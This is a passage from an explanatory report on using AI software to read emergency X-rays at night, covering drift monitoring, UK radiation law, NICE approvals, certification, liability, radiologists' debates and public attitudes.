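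A computer can check for some of these problems without a radiologist by counting how many X-rays the software flags. If the software normally flags 140 of 1,000 chest X-rays a month, chance will usually keep the count between about 118 and 162. A fall to 90 in the month after a new X-ray machine arrives should prompt someone to check. But the count can also change for other reasons, such as a bad influenza season. It can also miss a real failure. If the software stopped detecting free gas, the count would fall by only one a month, which is too little to distinguish from normal variation. Hospitals that count flags therefore still need to re-read films.

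Each update needs its own check. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues warn that vendors keep changing their training data, calibration and output, so published results may not apply to the version on sale. Changes in settings can also affect accuracy, as the visa centres found when they adjusted their threshold. Hospitals should keep a few hundred local X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, including portable films and rare emergencies, and run each new version on them before it goes live. They must not share these images with the vendor, which could use them to train the next version. They should also be able to return to the old version the same night.

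An outage is easier to detect than drift if somebody has prepared for it. The system can test itself every hour with an X-ray that has a known fracture and alert staff if the expected mark does not come back. During an outage, the screen should show "no AI result". The written plan has to name the person who will read the films until the software returns. In Taipei, that took two weeks. If the hospital has kept its contract with a remote radiology service, the service's on-call radiologist can read them.

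## What the law allows, and what doctors, hospitals and patients accept

British radiation law makes a trained person responsible for interpreting each X-ray, and official guidance does not let software do this instead, so a British hospital needs a person to read its X-rays at night even when its AI software works perfectly. Europe has certified one product to report normal chest X-rays on its own. In New York, the head of the largest public hospital system in the United States wants to replace many radiologists with AI if regulators allow it.

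### British law requires a trained reader

The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, or IR(ME)R, protect patients from unnecessary radiation by dividing the duties for every X-ray among four roles. The employer, usually an NHS trust, sets the procedures and decides who may do each task. The referrer requests the X-ray and supplies the clinical details. The practitioner decides whether the likely benefit justifies the radiation. The operator does the practical work, including interpreting the image, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* (2026). One person may fill several roles.

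Radiation law covers the interpretation of X-rays because an X-ray that nobody reads exposes the patient to radiation without benefit. The employer must therefore make sure that someone records a "clinical evaluation" of each image. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* defines this as an interpretation of the information from the exposure, including its implications.

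In April 2026, Nash and colleagues argued that these rules currently prohibit autonomous reporting in the UK because a human operator must be the final signatory. Official guidance supports their interpretation. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* treats reading software as optional equipment that may support a clinical evaluation but "cannot be used autonomously". The NHS's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, which covers England, likewise allows only trained human operators to be responsible for the evaluation.

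The government's guidance is not binding, and only a court could rule definitively on the regulations. The College's guidance quotes the government's, so it adds little independent support. Still, a hospital that ignored both would take a serious legal risk.

The phrase "final signatory" is a slightly misleading summary of the rule. The reader does not have to be a radiologist, and a note in the patient's record can count as the evaluation. But the College applies the rule to any reading that affects treatment, including the preliminary read at 3 a.m. When the emergency doctor looks for a crescent of gas, she is acting as an operator, and the hospital must have trained her, checked her competence and authorised her to do it. If she sends the man home because the software found nothing, without looking at the X-ray herself, she has used the software autonomously, even if a radiologist reports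 on the X-ray the next morning.

AI-assisted reading at night is lawful. In one of the College's examples, emergency doctors and nurse practitioners read X-rays at night using software that highlights possible fractures. The hospital has trained them to read X-rays and taught them the software's limitations. They look at every image in the study and write their conclusion in the patient's notes. The College also expects the hospital to list the software in an inventory and set standards for its performance.

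The same rule weakens the case for using AI on X-rays that nobody would otherwise read. A hospital with thousands of unread X-rays is already failing to record the evaluations that the law requires. Running AI on them would be worthwhile because it might find some missed disease, but a person would still have to evaluate every X-ray.

Hospitals can lawfully send the images to a remote radiologist, but the hospital and the radiologist's employer must share the information that each needs to comply with the law, such as the radiologist's training records. The College advises them to agree in advance how the radiologist will pass on urgent findings.

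Even if the radiation rules changed, data protection law would remain an obstacle. Nash and colleagues point out that it lets patients opt out of significant decisions made solely by automated processing, and they count a clinical diagnosis among these. A hospital that bought autonomous software would therefore still need a human reader on call at night in case a patient opted out, which would reduce the savings.

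### British reforms in 2026

In 2026 a National Commission set up by Britain's medical devices regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), reviewed the rules for AI in healthcare. It received 761 responses to its call for evidence. According to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, the commission found, among other things, that AI should support clinical decisions and that people should continue to oversee it.

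The commission published its recommendations on 10 September, according to the press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Several address problems a night service would face. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* lists a plan to approve the scope of software updates in advance, as the FDA does in the United States, and clearer ways to report problems after installation. The commission also wants hospitals to train staff in the tools they use.

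The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). But Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) explains that accepting them did not immediately change the law. The reforms are mainly about medical devices, while the obstacle to autonomous reporting is in radiation law. Better device regulation could produce the evidence for changing that law, but would not by itself make an AI report lawful.

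### NICE's conditional approval of fracture software

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) allows urgent care services to use four products (BoneView, RBfracture, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert) while their makers gather more evidence. The evidence period lasts two years from January 2025, after which NICE will decide whether the NHS can adopt the products routinely. NICE restricted a fifth product, Qure.ai's qMSK, to research because it found no studies comparing clinicians with and without the software.

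NICE considers the clinical risk low because a health professional still decides on treatment and the software does not replace the final radiology report. Like Nash and colleagues, NICE concluded that IR(ME)R rules out using these products without human interpretation.

The committee expects the software to help most where staff are inexperienced or working outside normal hours, and less where a specialist reports the X-ray before the patient leaves. It relied mainly on accuracy studies, such as one in which emergency doctors' sensitivity for fractures rose from 61% to 74% with BoneView. It estimated that the software costs about £1 a scan, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

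NICE's reasoning fits a hospital like the one in Milan, where a radiologist checks every X-ray in the morning. If the final report comes weeks later or never, one of NICE's two reasons for calling the risk low no longer applies. The reasoning also doesn't cover other emergencies. Rayvolve and TechCare Alert can look for a pneumothorax, but NICE assessed them only for fractures.

NICE wants each hospital to have a written protocol for disagreements between the clinician and the software. To limit over-reliance on the software, NICE suggests that clinicians interpret the X-ray before they look at the AI result.

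### Certification in Europe and the United States

European regulators classify medical devices by risk, from class I to class III. ChestLink has a class IIb certificate for autonomous reporting of chest X-rays with no abnormality, and Nash and colleagues describe it as the first of its kind. ChestLink may report without a reader because its certificate covers that specific use, not because it is in class IIb. NICE lists qMSK as class IIb too, although its maker sells it as an aid for clinicians, and lists the other four fracture products as class IIa.

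That use is narrow, because the certificate does not cover reporting abnormal X-rays, and in the Danish test ChestLink correctly cleared only about one in 16 emergency patients' X-rays.

A certificate also does not override British radiation law. Nash and colleagues find that using products such as ChestLink for reporting in the UK is currently illegal, but conclude that such products could improve reporting there "in the short term". The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the finding, unless they expect the government to amend the regulations soon.

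The EU's separate AI Act treats AI medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk. Makers will have to design these devices so that people can oversee them, but this requirement does not yet apply.

In the United States, the FDA clears each product for a stated purpose, such as sorting the queue or marking abnormalities. For both of these uses, a physician still has to interpret the image, and no product seems to have FDA clearance to report radiographs without a physician's reading. If a hospital treated the absence of an alert from triage software as a normal report, it would be using the software for a purpose the FDA had not assessed.

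### Who is responsible for a wrong reading

Suppose the emergency doctor and the software both miss the gas under the man's diaphragm, and he dies at home. His family could sue the doctor, the hospital or the software's maker, but not the software itself. According to Mondaq, a legal taskforce chaired by one of England's most senior judges has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales.

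If a clinician has read the image, she and her employer are the most likely to be held responsible. Nash and colleagues note that makers' instructions typically make the health professional responsible for every decision. Fergus Gleeson, a professor at Oxford University Hospitals, said at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology that users who act on an algorithm will be legally responsible if something goes wrong, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?*. He compared suing the developer with blaming a social media platform for its users' posts, which he said rarely succeeds in court.

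Gleeson's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the result that misleads the doctor comes from the AI developer, unlike a social media post, which a user writes. An EU product liability directive adopted in 2024 treats software as a product, so a maker may be liable for harm caused by a defect even if the maker was not negligent.

It would be much harder to blame the user if the software had cleared the X-ray on its own, because no clinician would have made the decision. Nash and colleagues report that some people would then hold the maker responsible and others the hospital that installed the software. Both views have merit, since the maker controls the program and its updates, while the hospital chooses where to use it and whether to check its results. The maker would seem more at fault if an update had stopped the software detecting free gas, and the hospital would if it had used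 a fracture product to rule out a perforation.

The National Commission recommends that contracts divide these responsibilities clearly. That would help a hospital recover money from a maker, but patients should not have to depend on a contract they never signed. Between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group told the commission that the present liability rules were insufficient or had significant gaps. Respondents to such consultations are not a representative sample, but the agreement between patients, clinicians and companies is striking. Nash and colleagues expect future court rulings to clarify who is liable.

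Legal responsibility extends beyond compensation. Under IR(ME)R, an operator may delegate a task but remains responsible for it. The regulations allow a defence of due diligence for those who took all reasonable steps to comply, and the Royal College of Radiologists recommends keeping records that would prove they did so. For a night service, useful records would include the doctor's own reading, the software version and the result displayed.

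Those records could also be used against the doctor. If the software flags free gas and she dismisses the flag, the stored image will show what she rejected. Fear of a lawsuit might lead some doctors to order a scan for every flag, and most flags are false when the condition is rare. A protocol that sets out when a doctor may overrule the software would protect patients from needless scans and give the doctor a better defence if she was wrong.

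### The New York proposal

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, a system of 11 hospitals. He said at a 2026 panel that the system could immediately replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if it took on the regulatory challenge, according to Futurism, which cites an article in Radiology Business. He gave the example of breast screening, where AI would read the images first and radiologists would look only at those it flagged as abnormal. He said this would bring major savings. He also said that AI was now better than people at spotting breast cancers, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026).

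Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only reading would immediately harm and kill patients. He said that AI companies easily fool hospital administrators, and that hospitals would happily cut costs at patients' expense as long as it was legal.

Katz's example is a saving in breast screening, where far more of the people are healthy than in an emergency department. It therefore has little bearing on emergency X-rays and is not evidence that using AI to read them is safe.

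Suhail's prediction goes too far if it covers every kind of autonomous reading. In Moscow, software cleared more than half of the chest X-rays from preventive check-ups, with few recorded misses. His warning is much more convincing for emergency patients, because nobody has shown that autonomous reading is safe for them. Futurism supports him by citing the Stanford experiment in which models described images they had never received. The experiment is a good reason not to give X-rays to a general-purpose chatbot, but it does not show that specialised screening software fails in the same way.

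Semafor reports that the number of radiologists in the United States has grown since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace them.

### Radiologists' arguments for and against autonomy

Two chest radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated autonomous chest X-ray reading at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) in December 2025. Saurabh Jha, who argued for it, said doctors now use chest X-rays less to diagnose disease than to check on treatment, for instance to confirm that a feeding tube is in the right place. He compared the X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine measures without a pathologist confirming each result (Carey, *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*).

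Jha also thinks that checking every AI result would defeat the purpose of using AI. According to Klenske, who covered the debate for RSNA's daily bulletin, Jha believes radiologists spend too much time on simple cases and too little on complex ones. He would keep them in charge of quality control. He also cited studies in which chest radiologists did worse with AI, although most of the experiments on readers found an improvement.

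Jha's argument is persuasive for an intensive care patient who has an X-ray every morning and whose diagnosis is already known, but it doesn't work for the man with a rigid abdomen, whose X-ray is meant to help make the diagnosis. For portable chest X-rays, Jha proposed an AI report covering only the position of tubes and lines, how well the lungs are filled with air, and whether there is a pneumothorax. That report would leave out free gas under the diaphragm, even if the software could detect it.

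Warren Gefter argued against full autonomy, saying that current models are not accurate or reliable enough and do not understand the clinical context. Some models have reported a hip replacement on a chest X-ray or referred to earlier images that did not exist. He also said that autonomous AI would need a system that continuously detects any loss of accuracy in real time, and that no such system exists.

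Gefter prefers that radiologists and AI work together, partly because they make different kinds of errors and could correct each other. The evidence that their errors differ is mixed, since in the study of lung pathology most of the AI's errors were on cases that the pathologists also got wrong. Gefter's proposal is also little help to a hospital with no radiologist at night.

The two men disagree less than the debate's format suggests. Gefter accepts autonomous AI for some narrow tasks, such as identifying normal chest X-rays or screening for tuberculosis where doctors are scarce. He also suggests letting AI handle the findings it reports with high confidence and sending the rest to a radiologist. This could suit a night service with a remote radiologist, provided somebody has checked that the high-confidence findings are reliable.

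Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford who judged the debate, took neither side. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, she estimates that 15–20% of AI-written reports contain unsupported statements. In her comparison of four report-writing models, 5% to 55% of reports contained such statements, depending on the model, and 28% to 67% were acceptable. She wants no hallucinations, consistent findings and a clear legal framework before AI works alone.

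A report with no hallucinations could still be unsafe, because Hong's definition of hallucination, like that of Lim and colleagues, leaves out false findings and missed findings. A limit on errors that change treatment would be a more useful requirement.

In an informal poll by RSNA's daily bulletin, 68.4% of respondents agreed with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha. A show of opinion among the session's audience suggested that wide-ranging autonomous reading of chest X-rays could be 20 years away. Neither poll reliably measures radiologists' views, and the audience's forecast is weak evidence of when the technology will be ready.

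At the European congress, Gleeson said there was little evidence that radiologists read chest X-rays better than other well-trained people who do it for a living. He worried that others would use AI without national training, examinations or audit. This is a reasonable worry about emergency doctors, who read X-rays among many other duties. Annemiek Snoeckx, who heads radiology at Antwerp University Hospital, warned that trainees who simply confirm AI results may never learn to read images properly. She thinks AI could equally improve their skills, depending on how hospitals teach with it.

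British professional bodies want AI to assist clinicians. IPEM's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a joint statement by medical physicists, radiologists and radiographers, says that AI must not replace clinical expertise. A January 2026 position paper from the Royal College of Radiologists says that its members have limited trust in the tools' accuracy and are uneasy about liability. It also reports that 56% of radiology departments found that AI made no difference to their workload, and 37% found that it increased their workload. These organisations have an interest in protecting their members' work, just as Katz has an interest in cutting costs, but the workload figures weaken the claim that AI is already saving radiologists' time.

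### What the public and patients accept

In a survey published in the Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. The polling company J.L. Partners questioned 1,021 adults in Great Britain through an online panel in December 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population. The respondents were members of the public, and many may never have waited for an urgent X-ray result. Nash and colleagues cite these figures, but their reference leads to a 2023 journal article, which predates the survey.

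The company asked which of these arrangements came closest to their own view.

| Preferred arrangement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A radiologist examines the scan, using AI as a tool | 39% |
| AI works independently, and a doctor checks its results afterwards | 36% |
| Doctors examine scans without AI | 13% |
| AI works independently, without a radiologist's input | 5% |
| Don't know | 7% |

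Respondents chose one favourite option. The 80% is the sum of the three answers that include AI, so it includes the 5% who favoured autonomous AI, though the two figures are often quoted as if they came from separate questions about support. Someone who preferred a radiologist with AI might still have accepted AI alone if the only alternative was to wait until morning.

The second answer is closest to a night service in which AI reads first and a radiologist checks in the morning. It was the choice of 36% of respondents, so people may be more open to that arrangement than the 5% suggests. But the question did not mention that the check might be delayed or that a doctor might begin treatment in the meantime. Some of those respondents would surely object to waiting eight hours for the check if they had a suspected perforation.

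The College's report also gives 59% "support" for AI analysing scans alongside a radiologist. But that figure comes from a question about what people believed AI was capable of doing, and people can think AI capable of a task without wanting it used that way.

Only 40% of respondents were comfortable with AI in healthcare generally, compared with 76% of those very familiar with AI. The College takes this as a reason to inform the public. That may help, but people who already like AI are also more likely to learn about it. Among people with a long-term illness, 32% were comfortable, compared with 41% of those who considered themselves healthy, so the people who use hospitals most may be harder to persuade.

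Surveys of patients have had similar results. Silverberg describes one led by a radiology trainee in Ireland, in which patients were generally positive about AI but overwhelmingly wanted radiologists to stay closely involved. *Patient Views on AI in Radiology* reports strong opposition to autonomous AI among people attending a London radiology department. Support for autonomous AI did not differ between men and women, and the researchers found no evidence that attitudes varied with age or ethnicity.

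Patients also want to know when a hospital is using AI. NICE's committee concluded that staff should tell people with suspected fractures about the software and explain who interprets the X-ray. Nash and colleagues would also label AI-generated reports and tell patients how to ask for a radiologist's opinion. An emergency doctor working at night could do much of this in two sentences, by telling the patient that she read the X-ray with the help of software and, if it is true, that a radiologist will check it in the morning.
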